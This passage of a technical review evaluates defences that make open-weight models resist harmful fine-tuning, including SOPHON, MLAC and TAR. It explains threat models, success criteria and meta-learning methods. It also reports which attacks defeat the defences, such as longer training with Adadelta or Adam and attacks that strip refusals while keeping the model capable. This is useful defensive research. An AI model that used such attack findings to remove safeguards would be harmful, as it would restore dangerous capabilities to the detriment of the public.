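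Several threat models leave out anyone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) does so on the grounds that an attacker with a large share of the pre-training budget could build a model without safeguards. Changing the published weights can't hinder someone who doesn't use them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests leaving such people to compute governance, rules about who can get large amounts of computing power. Rosati and colleagues also exclude distillation, in which the attacker trains a different model to imitate the protected one.

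Excluding training from scratch makes sense for large language models, which few organisations can afford to pre-train, but less sense for small classifiers. In Deng and colleagues' digit-recognition tests, a network trained from scratch also reached high accuracy, so an attacker who gave up on the protected model would lose little. They treat training from scratch as the attacker's worst case, because it is always available.

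### "Any strategy" and the strategies in the tests

A threat model that allows any fine-tuning strategy covers far more attacks than the experiments that follow it usually test. Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON with three ways of setting up the fine-tuning, five optimizers, five learning rates and five batch sizes. These options allow 375 combinations, but the team mostly changed one setting at a time from a default, which gives about 15. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it can miss combinations that defeat the defence, and it provides little evidence about methods that were not on the list.

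After Deng and colleagues trained the protected model for 20 epochs with the default optimizer, its accuracy on the restricted task was about 15%, close to guessing. With three of the other optimizers, accuracy was still rising, so they trained for another 30 epochs. The model then reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, 10 to 13 percentage points better than training from scratch. They point out that this took about ten times as many epochs, but an attacker who may use any strategy may also use Adam and train for longer.

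SOPHON also had little testing against LoRA. Deng and colleagues tried LoRA on a classifier and found in preliminary experiments that SOPHON still worked, but they called for wider tests. They also protected an image generator against learning faces, but fine-tuned it only by updating the whole model. Most of the celebrity deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai were tagged as LoRA.

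Nobody can test every attack strategy. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard attack can vary in learning rate, length and algorithm, that training data also has a large effect, and that existing defences train against only a narrow class of attacks. Some tampering, such as pruning, merging models or editing weights directly, needs no fine-tuning. Many of these threat models leave it out, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a developer's worst-case analysis has to cover it.

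A narrow test can refute a broad claim of resistance, because one successful attack is enough. *A Few Steps Further* gives the attacker full control over training but varies little except its length, so that nobody can attribute the results to an unusually clever attack. A defender who wants to show that a model resists every strategy needs broader tests.

| Source | What the adversary wants | What the adversary has | Attacks in the tests | Left out |
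|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Good performance in the restricted domain | The weights, samples from the domain, perhaps knowledge of SOPHON, and any fine-tuning strategy | About 15 combinations of ordinary settings | Wider tests of LoRA |
| Henderson and colleagues | The best result on the blocked task | The weights, a few examples and a set of procedures to search | Fine-tuning with 50 trials, up to 1,000 steps | Adapters and other advanced methods; plentiful data |
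| Hossain and colleagues | A model that complies and stays competent | The weights and internal states | Eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on internal states, 40 trials each | Safeguards that don't rely on refusal |
| *A Few Steps Further* | A model that complies and stays competent | The weights and full control over training | LoRA on 9,000 examples for three epochs, at three learning rates | Other data, losses and optimizers |
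| Rosati and colleagues | A model useful for harm, such as weapons development | The weights, with varying skill and budget | Fine-tuning with several optimizers, and an attack that uses knowledge of the defence | Training from scratch; distillation |
| Russinovich | Hazardous instructions that can be trusted | The weights and knowledge of the defence, but no source of correct answers | Removal of refusals, repeated questions and some further training | Training on correct answers; a public unprotected copy |

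A defender could avoid the mismatch by naming the attacks a claim covers. For SOPHON's main classifier, such a claim might read: "After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with the Momentum optimizer, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 200, accuracy on the restricted task was about 15%. After 50 epochs with Adadelta, it was about 79%." A developer could compare those figures with the resources a likely attacker has, which is hard to do with a claim that covers any strategy.

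## Deciding when the adversary has failed

Whether 79% accuracy on a restricted task counts as a success for the adversary depends on the baseline. Deng and colleagues compare SOPHON's protected model with the original model and set three goals. In the formulas, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the protected model, and φ is the adversary's fine-tuning. L_S and L_A are the average losses in the original and restricted domains, so higher values mean worse performance.

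| Goal | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Intactness | In the original domain, the protected model does about as well as the original | L_S(f_θ) ≈ L_S(f₀) |
| Non-transferability | In the restricted domain, the protected model as released does much worse than the fine-tuned original | L_A(f_θ) ≫ L_A(φ(f₀)) |
| Non-fine-tunability | In the restricted domain, the protected model still does much worse after the adversary has fine-tuned it | L_A(φ(f_θ)) ≫ L_A(φ(f₀)) |

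In the paper, the last formula has the fine-tuned protected model on both sides, so no model could satisfy it. Non-transferability is the special case in which the φ on the left changes nothing, but only if the right-hand side is the fine-tuned original model.

The symbols ≈ and ≫ don't specify how large the differences are, so readers have to judge. The main classifier's accuracy in the original domain dropped from 99.6% to 96.2%, which means that the protected model made more than nine times as many mistakes. The four other networks that Deng and colleagues tested lost between 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

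In the restricted domain, the defender should aim to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing and no lower. With ten classes, a random guess is right 10% of the time, but at the two lowest learning rates the protected classifier scored about 1% after 20 epochs. Scoring below chance is not stronger protection, because a model that picks the right class so rarely must still hold some information about which class is right. Henderson and colleagues noticed this problem in tasks with two classes, where a model can do as badly as possible by swapping the labels. Because an attacker could swap them back, Henderson and colleagues adjusted their training method to prevent this.

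### Training from scratch as the benchmark

The formulas compare the protected model with the fine-tuned original, but Deng and colleagues also state a stricter aim, that fine-tuning the protected model should take at least as many resources as training from scratch. The attacker can always train from scratch, so no defence can leave them worse off than that. Deng and colleagues call it a partial success if the attacker does better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original model.

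Henderson and colleagues build the same benchmark into two measures of cost. The first is for attackers who have few examples:

E_data(n) = max over f in F of M(f(θ̃, Dₙ)) − max over f in F of M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

The first term is the attacker's best result with the published weights θ̃, and the second is the best result with random weights θʳ. The difference is averaged over several values of n. An average of zero or less means the published model gives the attacker no advantage over random weights.

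The second measure is for attackers who have plenty of examples. It fixes a level of performance, p, and compares the cost of reaching it:

E_compute(p) = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ̃, p)

C can be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, settings tried or hours. A positive result means the published model saves the attacker work.

Both measures are informative only if pre-training helps with the harmful task. In the biographies that Henderson and colleagues used, a randomly initialized network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after seeing ten examples. This left a pre-trained model little room to do better, so the researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task harder.

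In some of SOPHON's tests, starting from a pre-trained model gave the attacker little or no advantage over training from scratch. After 20 epochs on the restricted task, the unprotected version of ResNet-18 reached 71.5% accuracy, while the same network trained from scratch reached 72.1%. SOPHON held the protected version to 12.0%, but an attacker could do as well by training a new network as by fine-tuning the unprotected one. On MNIST, one of the digit-recognition tasks, pre-training added only 0.6 points to the main classifier's accuracy.

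The benchmark also needs good settings. The main classifier, trained from scratch for 20 epochs, reached 54.9% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 62.8% at 10⁻². A defender who used the lower figure would overstate what the attacker gains from the published weights. Henderson and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the best result from training from scratch from the best result with the published weights.

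*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses a related benchmark for linear models. The attacker trains a linear classifier on the features that the published model produces. The model meets the benchmark if this is harder than training the classifier on the raw input, as an attacker without the model would do.

### A worked example: blocked or delayed?

The results for SOPHON's main classifier depend heavily on the choice of attack. Deng and colleagues trained it to recognise ten classes of ordinary photographs. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The researchers fine-tuned the original and protected models for 20 epochs with the default settings, and trained a network from scratch.

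| Starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Difference from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% | |
| Original model | 84.8% | +22.1 points |
| Protected model | 15.2% | −47.5 points |

Deng and colleagues do not calculate these differences, which correspond to Henderson and colleagues' data-cost measure but use a single fine-tuning procedure instead of a search. Before protection, the published weights gave an attacker a 22.1-point advantage over starting from scratch. After protection, the attacker would have done much better starting from scratch, so on this evidence SOPHON blocked the task.

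Searching for the best attack changes the result. With the Adadelta optimizer, the protected model reached 56.4% accuracy after 20 epochs and 78.8% after the extra 30 epochs. Deng and colleagues report that this is 13.4 points above training from scratch, which implies a from-scratch accuracy of about 65.4%, higher than the 62.7% in the main comparison.

| Attack on the protected model | Protected model | From scratch | Difference | Verdict |
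|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 20 epochs | 15.2% | 62.7% | −47.5 points | Blocked |
| Adadelta, 20 epochs | 56.4% | 64.4% | −8.0 points | Blocked so far |
| Adadelta, 50 epochs | 78.8% | about 65.4% | +13.4 points | Delayed |

The last row shows a fairly large partial success for the attacker. The original model levelled off at 87.3% with Adadelta, about 22 points above training from scratch, and the attacker recovered roughly three fifths of that benefit from pre-training.

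Deng and colleagues counted 40 to 50 epochs for the attack, compared with three or four for training from scratch. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the accuracy the attacker needs. For about 56% accuracy, starting from scratch is better, since it took at most five epochs with Adadelta while the protected model took 20. For 75%, the protected model is better, because the networks trained from scratch levelled off around ten points lower. Henderson and colleagues' compute-cost measure would therefore be negative at the first level and positive at the second, so a defender who reports it should give the value of p.

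For an attacker who could have used the unprotected model, protection turned one epoch of work into about fifty, because that model reached 80.1% after a single epoch with Adadelta. At 250 steps per epoch, fifty epochs is 12,500 steps, which is still a small job for a network with 54 million parameters.

Averages over repeated runs can also hide a successful attack. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment five times. With a third optimizer, Adagrad, the protected model's accuracy after the extra training averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. This spread suggests that some runs recovered most of the lost accuracy while others hardly improved. An attacker would keep the best run, which may have succeeded even though the average is below the from-scratch benchmark.

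### Strong and weak resistance

The definition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes blocking an attack from delaying it. Let h(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and let c be the highest harmfulness the defender accepts.

- Strong resistance: h(t) ≤ c for every t, however long the attacker trains.
- Weak resistance: h(t) ≤ c until some step T, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

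If c is the accuracy of a network trained from scratch, SOPHON's classifier has weak resistance to Adadelta, with T between 20 and 50 epochs. An experiment can refute strong resistance but cannot establish it, because every experiment ends. Showing strong resistance therefore requires a proof, and most existing theory is about how large T can be.

Resistance is one of the paper's four conditions. The second, stability, is close to intactness, but it also requires that the defence does not make the model easier to manipulate with prompts. The other two are generalisation to harmful examples the defender did not have, and trainability, which is optional.

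These conditions can conflict. Nguyen and colleagues measured BECON's resistance with harmful questions, its effect on general ability with four benchmarks, and its trainability with three harmless tasks. They found a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance, so a resistance score is of little use without the other scores.

Whether a defence counts as successful can depend on the choice of c. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests two options. The strict one is the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. The lenient one requires only that the defended model ends up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper describes meeting only the lenient standard as a useful first goal on difficult datasets, but not as a real defence.

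The results in *A Few Steps Further* show the weakness of the lenient standard. The study scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for a harmful request. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. All six would pass the lenient standard because they scored lower than the undefended model, although the difference is far too small to matter.

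Counting any increase in harmfulness as a failure of the defence can also mislead. Every defence fails by that standard, because harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs with a defended model. But the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and an attacker would gain little from the smallest ones. A defender should therefore report the scores as well as the number of failures.

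### Harmful and still capable

For a classifier, accuracy on the restricted task measures most of what the attacker wants. But an attacker needs a language model to stay competent as well as comply with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B, an open model, using the settings that made it most harmful, regardless of the effect on its abilities. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. The model still looked dangerous on the harmfulness measure, but they doubt that such a damaged model would be much help to anyone.

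In one evaluation of 21 models, an attack could lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its starting value. Qwen3-8B, for example, still had to score about 53% after the attack. Among the settings that met this limit, the one with the highest harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was selected. Even with the limit, the best attack on each model brought harmfulness above 0.74. Raising the limit to 20% increased harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

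The limit did not protect any of the 21 models from its worst attack, but it can change whether a particular attack counts as a success, as four runs from *A Few Steps Further* show. Vaccine, CTRAP and VAA are defences. The study measured capability as average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

| Defence and model, at the highest learning rate | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability before and after | Relative change |
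|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 | +19% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 | −13% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 | −44% |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 | −11% |

The study sets no limit on capability loss and does not calculate the percentages in the last column. If a developer regards a harmfulness score of 0.2 or more as dangerous, three of the four attacks succeed when there is no limit on capability loss. Two succeed with a limit of 20%, and only the attack on Vaccine succeeds with a limit of 10%.

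These counts use the model from the end of each run, which can favour the defence, because an attacker can save copies during training and keep the best one. In the attack on CTRAP, for example, the model may at some point have been harmful while having lost less than 10% of its capability. A fair test would apply the limit to every saved copy and choose the most harmful one that passes.

The test also needs a baseline for measuring capability loss. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout the attack, but the protected model's capability was 0.425 before the attack, 36% lower than the unprotected model's 0.664. A test that uses only the protected model as its baseline leaves out this damage from the defence.

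Hossain and colleagues found a similar case with TAR, the defence from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of a Llama model by 0.12, one of the few improvements they saw from any defence. But before the attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the gap arose because the protected model often wrote out an answer when the test asked for a letter, but its score rose only to 24% when another language model graded the answers for content.

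If a model scores 18%, a limit of 10% allows the score to fall by less than two points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, and chance alone can easily move the score that much in a sample of that size. The defender should therefore first check that the protected model is still intact by comparing it with the unprotected model. If it fails that check, its resistance to attack matters less, because few people would want to use it.

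Some defences are meant to destroy the model's abilities during an attack, so a run that stops after few training steps can be a good result for the defender. Rosati and colleagues tried to retrain a Llama model on knowledge of biological hazards that another method, ELM, had removed. They stopped training when the model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly, or when its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled, which they took as a sign of collapse. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, training without the SpecDef defence stopped after an average of 23 steps, with a score of 62%. With SpecDef, it stopped after 10 steps with a score of 19%, because the model had collapsed. They count collapse as a success for the defence, so a reader can't interpret the number of steps without knowing why the run stopped.

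General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to whether a model can help with a particular harmful task. Hossain and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro with tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, each of the other scores also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to measure general damage, but a model could keep its general knowledge and still give wrong answers about a dangerous subject.

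The harmfulness score may not reveal the errors in the false procedures that Russinovich trains models to produce. Answers score higher if they comply with the request, go into detail and sound convincing, and a false procedure can do all three. If the adversary needs instructions that work, a test of success also has to check whether the answers are correct.

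## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning

After specifying the restricted task, the attacker and what counts as failure, the defender still has to find weights that meet those specifications. Deng and colleagues knew of no reliable formula for predicting how well a model will do after fine-tuning, so, like Henderson and colleagues, they carry out the fine-tuning. During protection, the defender repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how well the copy does on the restricted task, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do worse.

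The technique comes from research with the opposite aim. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted models that could learn a new task from a few examples. They took a practice task, ran one or more gradient steps from the current weights θ to reach adapted weights θ′, and measured the loss there. Then they changed θ so that the loss at θ′ would be smaller:

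θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ)

minimise over θ: the sum of L(θ′) over the practice tasks

α is the learning rate of the simulated run. The result is a model that is easy to fine-tune. To block a task, a defender instead changes θ so that the loss at θ′ is larger. Chelsea Finn co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the one that introduced task blocking.

### SOPHON's objective and its two loops

Deng and colleagues first write the defender's problem with a limit. The restricted loss after fine-tuning should be as high as possible, while the loss in the original domain may rise by no more than a tolerance λ. Because this is hard to solve, they combine the two aims in one objective:

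minimise over θ: −E[L_A(φ(f_θ))] + μ · L_S(f_θ)

As before, f_θ is the protected model, φ is the adversary's fine-tuning, and L_A and L_S are the losses in the restricted and original domains. E is an average over fine-tuning strategies, and μ sets how much the original domain matters. The combined version no longer has a fixed limit on the damage to the original domain, so the defender has to find a good balance by trial. The actual algorithm does not use μ, and the balance depends instead on two learning rates and on how many updates of each kind the defender runs.

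The algorithm starts from the original weights and alternates between two loops. The suppression loop works as follows:

1. Choose a fine-tuning setting at random and copy the current model.
2. Fine-tune the copy for one step on a batch of restricted data.
3. Measure the copy's error on a different batch of restricted data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy has taken 50 steps.
5. Add up the errors from every step and every copy, and change the weights of the original to raise the total.

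The reinforcement loop then repairs the damage by training the model normally on a batch from the original domain. By default, Deng and colleagues run each loop once per round, for 800 rounds.

Step 5 counts the errors throughout the simulated fine-tuning because an attacker can stop at any point and keep the model as it is then. If only the last error counted, the defender would not notice a copy that did well after 20 steps and badly after 50.

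Each simulated run uses one of five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and one of five batch sizes from 50 to 250. It starts from a copy of the model, either intact or with the last layer reset to random values. Every run updates all the weights with Adam, which Deng and colleagues chose to represent a powerful attacker.

These choices affect how much the later tests can show. The tests drew learning rates and batch sizes from the same ranges as the simulation, so SOPHON's success there is evidence about attacks like the simulated ones. Of the five optimizers, only Adam appeared in the simulation, yet it was one of those that eventually recovered most of the lost accuracy, so an unfamiliar optimizer can't explain that result. The length of the attack is a more likely reason, since the simulated copies took 50 steps, while the attacker took 5,000 in the standard test and 12,500 in the extended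 one.

Simulating longer attacks would take a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues ran one copy of the model on each of three large graphics processors, and their 800 rounds already required 120,000 simulated steps.

### The first-order shortcut

To carry out step 5, the defender needs to know how the copy's error would change if the original weights changed slightly. The effect passes through every step of the simulated run. For a run of one step, the exact gradient and the one that SOPHON uses are:

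exact: (I − αH) · ∇L(θ′)

shortcut: ∇L(θ′)

∇L(θ′) is the gradient of the test loss at the copy's weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the attacker's gradient changes when the starting weights change. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A run of 50 steps has 50 factors like the one in brackets, and they take a lot of computation. The first-order shortcut drops them all, which treats any shift in the starting weights as if it carried over in full to the end of the run.

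The shortcut's error can be large even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the loss is ½hθ² and αh is 0.1. Each step then brings the parameter 10% closer to the minimum. After 50 steps, a shift in the starting point has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰ of its original size, or about 0.5%, so the shortcut gives a gradient nearly 200 times too large. In a network with many parameters, shifts shrink at different rates in different directions, so the shortcut's gradient can also point the wrong way.

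The Hessian also contains the information about how to change the attacker's steps. A defender might want starting weights from which the attacker's gradients are small or misleading. With the shortcut, training may still find such weights, but the update does not optimize for them.

Finn and colleagues had good reasons to expect a small loss. On a standard test of learning from a few pictures, their exact method was 48.7% accurate with one example per class, and the shortcut was 48.1% accurate. With five examples per class, both reached about 63.1%. The shortcut also made the computation about 33% faster. They suggested that many networks are almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero. But they were simulating only a few steps of helpful fine-tuning, and a model's weights can move a long way over 50 steps.

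*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) proves that, for simulated runs of one step, the exact method can bring the gradient of its objective arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the shortcut can get stuck at a gradient size proportional to ασ. Here α is the simulated learning rate and σ measures how much gradients vary between tasks. The shortcut's error is therefore negligible if α is small or the tasks are alike.

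Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may make SOPHON less accurate, and leave a better approximation to future work. A later defence for language models uses the same approximation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a bound on the approximation's error, which grows with the length of the real attack and with the gap between simulated and real steps. In the paper's experiments, simulating 50 steps gave weak protection, which improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that.

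### Why the ordinary loss diverges

The suppression loop has to increase the copy's error. Deng and colleagues tried the obvious method, maximising cross-entropy, but training often broke down. The loss jumped abruptly in some runs and stopped being a valid number in others.

The reason lies in the slope of the loss. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If p_c is the probability of the right class, cross-entropy is −log p_c, and its slopes with respect to the scores are:

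right class: p_c − 1

any other class i: p_i

In ordinary training, p_c rises towards 1 and all the slopes shrink towards zero, so the updates become small. When the defender maximises the loss, p_c falls towards 0 and the slope for the right class approaches −1, its steepest value. Because the loss also has no upper limit, training keeps making large changes to a model that is already completely wrong.

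Deng and colleagues replace this with losses that the defender can minimise. The inverse cross-entropy loss is −log(1 − p_c), which is low when the model gives the right class a low probability. Its slope for the right class is the product of two factors. The loss changes with p_c at a rate of 1/(1 − p_c), and p_c changes with its score at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c). The term 1 − p_c cancels, which leaves:

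right class: p_c

any other class i: −p_i · p_c / (1 − p_c)

Both go to zero as p_c does, so the updates shrink as the defender gets closer to the goal.

| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Size of its slope | Inverse cross-entropy | Size of its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

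Inverse cross-entropy is lowest when the model never picks the right class. This may be why the protected classifier sometimes scored far below chance.

The uniform-distribution loss avoids this problem. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over all C classes, and its slope for each class is p_i − 1/C. With ten classes, the slopes are zero when every class has a probability of 10%. This loss doesn't use the labels, so it blocks every classification task on the restricted pictures.

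Image generators need a different loss. Deng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to a picture so that it can remove that noise. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. Maximising this loss fails, as before, because its slope grows with the error. The denial-of-service loss is instead the squared size of the predicted noise. Its slope is twice the prediction, so it is zero when the model predicts no noise and therefore leaves a noisy picture as it is.

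Deng and colleagues used the two classification losses more than 200 times and saw no instability. The denial-of-service loss was also stable throughout training. Hong and colleagues describe the general technique as giving the model a substitute target, and report that such methods converge better than those that maximise an error.

The balance between the loops still needs adjusting for each loss. In the example commands that Deng and colleagues published with their code, the reinforcement setting equals the suppression setting for the uniform-distribution loss, is about 1.7 times as large for inverse cross-entropy, and is 40 times as large for denial of service.

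These losses make the defender's training stable, but they alone don't stop an attacker, who fine-tunes with ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is steepest when the model gives the right class almost no probability. Any resistance has to come from how the rest of the network turns that slope into weight changes, which the simulated runs are meant to shape.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

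Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), from Henderson and colleagues, also simulates an attacker, but this attacker improves during training. The model has a shared body, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and small heads that use those numbers to make predictions. In their experiment on biographies, one head predicts the person's profession, the task to keep, and the adversarial head predicts the person's gender, the task to block.

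In the inner loop, a copy of the body and the adversarial head train on gender for a number of steps, K. In the outer loop, the defender measures the copy's gender loss after each step, along with the original model's profession loss. Three updates follow:

- The body changes to lower the profession loss minus the average gender loss.
- The adversarial head and the attacker's learning rate change to lower the average gender loss.
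- The profession head changes to lower the profession loss.

As the body gets harder to adapt, the simulated attacker starts with a better head and learning rate. SOPHON's simulated attackers instead use the same list of settings in every round. With a learned attacker, the defender does not have to guess which learning rate is most dangerous, but the simulated attacks vary less than they would if settings were chosen at random from a wide range.

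With two classes, a model can reach a high gender loss just by swapping the labels. If it gives the right answer a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6, which looks like excellent protection, but swapping the labels back cuts the loss to 0.01.

To close the loophole, Henderson and colleagues calibrate the copy's answers before measuring its loss. At each step, they find the linear adjustment of the scores, with entries between −1 and 1, that makes the right answers most likely. Swapping the labels is a permitted adjustment, so the defender gains nothing from a model that merely flips them, and the body has to lose the information that separates the classes.

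Calibration should also prevent the runaway loss that Deng and colleagues encountered. An all-zero adjustment is allowed, and it gives both classes a probability of 50%, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The best adjustment does at least as well, so the average calibrated loss can't exceed log 2.

Henderson and colleagues tested BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, after protecting it for 50,000 rounds. The attacker had 50 trials, and a search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for each new one. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different random seeds and examples. For every number of examples they tried, the protected model did about as well as a model with random weights.

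### Whether the simulation is necessary

Both teams compared their method with one that does not simulate fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues used adversarial censoring, an older technique for removing information from a network. Censoring trains a head to predict gender and changes the body to make that head fail. This is the same as MLAC with K set to zero and no calibration. After fine-tuning, censoring had no apparent effect, while MLAC with 16 simulated steps performed close to random weights. Calibration made only a modest difference on average.

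Sixteen steps were enough here but 50 were too few for SOPHON, possibly because the attackers had different amounts of data. Henderson and colleagues' attacker had few examples, so a longer run mostly repeated them, while SOPHON's attacker had thousands of pictures to learn from.

Deng and colleagues compared SOPHON with the original non-transferable learning method from 2021. They applied the 2021 method to the same classifier, then fine-tuned the resulting model on CIFAR-10, the restricted task.

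| Fine-tuning | Unprotected model | Non-transferable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Whole model, 1 epoch | 42.8% | 11.7% |
| Whole model, 5 epochs | 78.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole model, 20 epochs | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Whole model with a new last layer, 20 epochs | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| New last layer only, 20 epochs | 44.5% | 56.2% |

The protection delayed the attacker for about one epoch and was almost gone after five. SOPHON limited the same three attacks to 10–15% after 20 epochs.

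In the first row, the unprotected model also scored about 10%, because its ten outputs stood for different classes, so a test without fine-tuning can reveal little in this setting. More surprisingly, the last row shows that when the attacker trained only a new last layer, the non-transferable model did better than the unprotected one, so its features had become more useful for the restricted task. One possible reason is that the defender had trained it on restricted pictures.

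Hong and colleagues got different results in an independent comparison of SOPHON and four non-transferable methods on VGG-13, an image network, with CIFAR and STL as the two domains. They allowed each method up to 50 epochs of protection, then attacked with a tenth of the training data for up to 50 epochs. The table gives the best result among four ways of fine-tuning on the restricted domain.

| Method | Restricted accuracy as released | Best restricted accuracy after fine-tuning |
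|---|---|---|
| NTL (the 2021 method) | 9.9% | 37.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% |

SOPHON did worst, although it was the only one of the five that simulates fine-tuning. It also reduced accuracy in the original domain the most, to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model.

This is a serious result, but the test conditions were unfavourable to SOPHON. The two datasets show the same kinds of animals and vehicles under the same labels, so the model had to recognise a truck in one dataset and fail to recognise it in the other. Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON for restricted tasks whose classes differ from those of the original task. SOPHON may also have needed more training than the limit allowed, since Hong and colleagues say it needs an extremely high number of epochs. Restricted accuracy was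 24.8% before any attack, well above chance, which suggests that the protection was never complete. Simulation appears to help only if the defender can run enough of it and the restricted task is different enough from the original one.

### Faces, digits and other networks

Deng and colleagues also protected a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The restricted domain was CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They measured the error in predicting noise, where a higher error is better for the defender.

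| Starting point | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 15 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | | 0.614 | 0.511 | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Original model | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 0.445 | |
| Protected model | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.750 | 0.705 |

The protected model's error started close to 1, roughly that of a model that predicts no noise, which is what the denial-of-service loss is designed to produce. After 20 epochs it was still worse than a new model after one epoch, and in the sample pictures it could hardly remove noise from faces. In the original domain, its error rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

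But the protected model's error was still falling, by 0.142 between epochs 5 and 15 and by another 0.045 in the last five epochs. When Deng and colleagues saw a similar trend in the classifier attacks, they ran those attacks for longer, and the attacks succeeded. They don't report a longer run for the generator, so its result is best read as a delay of at least 20 epochs.

The error is also an indirect measure of what an attacker wants. Before any fine-tuning, the original model predicted noise on faces slightly better than a model trained on faces from scratch for 20 epochs. It had learned to remove noise from pictures of many kinds of things, and much of that skill carries over to faces. A low error therefore does not show that a model can produce a convincing face of a particular person. On FFHQ, a second set of face photographs, fine-tuning did not reduce the protected model's error.

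For classifiers, Deng and colleagues tried five restricted domains. CIFAR-10 is the one they tested most, and the other four gave these accuracies after 20 epochs:

| Restricted domain | From scratch | Original model | Protected model | Protected model in the original domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC (objects) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL (objects) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
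| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

The attack on SVHN probably failed, even though the model reached 19.6% accuracy. The accuracy was at that level after the first epoch and stayed there in all five repeats. About 19.6% of the SVHN test pictures show the digit 1, so a model that answers "1" every time would get the same score. The MNIST model stayed at 11.3% for 15 epochs, which matches the share of 1s in that test set.

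A model stuck on one answer fits both teams' description of the protected weights as lying in a local optimum, where a small step in any direction increases the loss, or in a similar place that is hard to leave. Henderson and colleagues accept that an attacker could get out by resetting part of the network, which in the extreme case would mean resetting most of it and losing the benefit of pre-training. Deng and colleagues tested the other optimizers only on CIFAR-10, so it is not known whether the digit classifiers would also have recovered with Adam or Adadelta.

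They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on five networks with 9.6 million to 53.9 million parameters. After 20 epochs, the protected networks reached 11.9% to 18.0% accuracy, while networks trained from scratch reached 61.5% to 78.8%. The smallest network, VGG, was the easiest to attack.

### Scale and shared data

Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at combining the two aims, because the larger networks kept higher accuracy in the original domain. Their figures give this little support. Most of the gap existed before protection, which lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in the smallest network and 3.4 in the largest.

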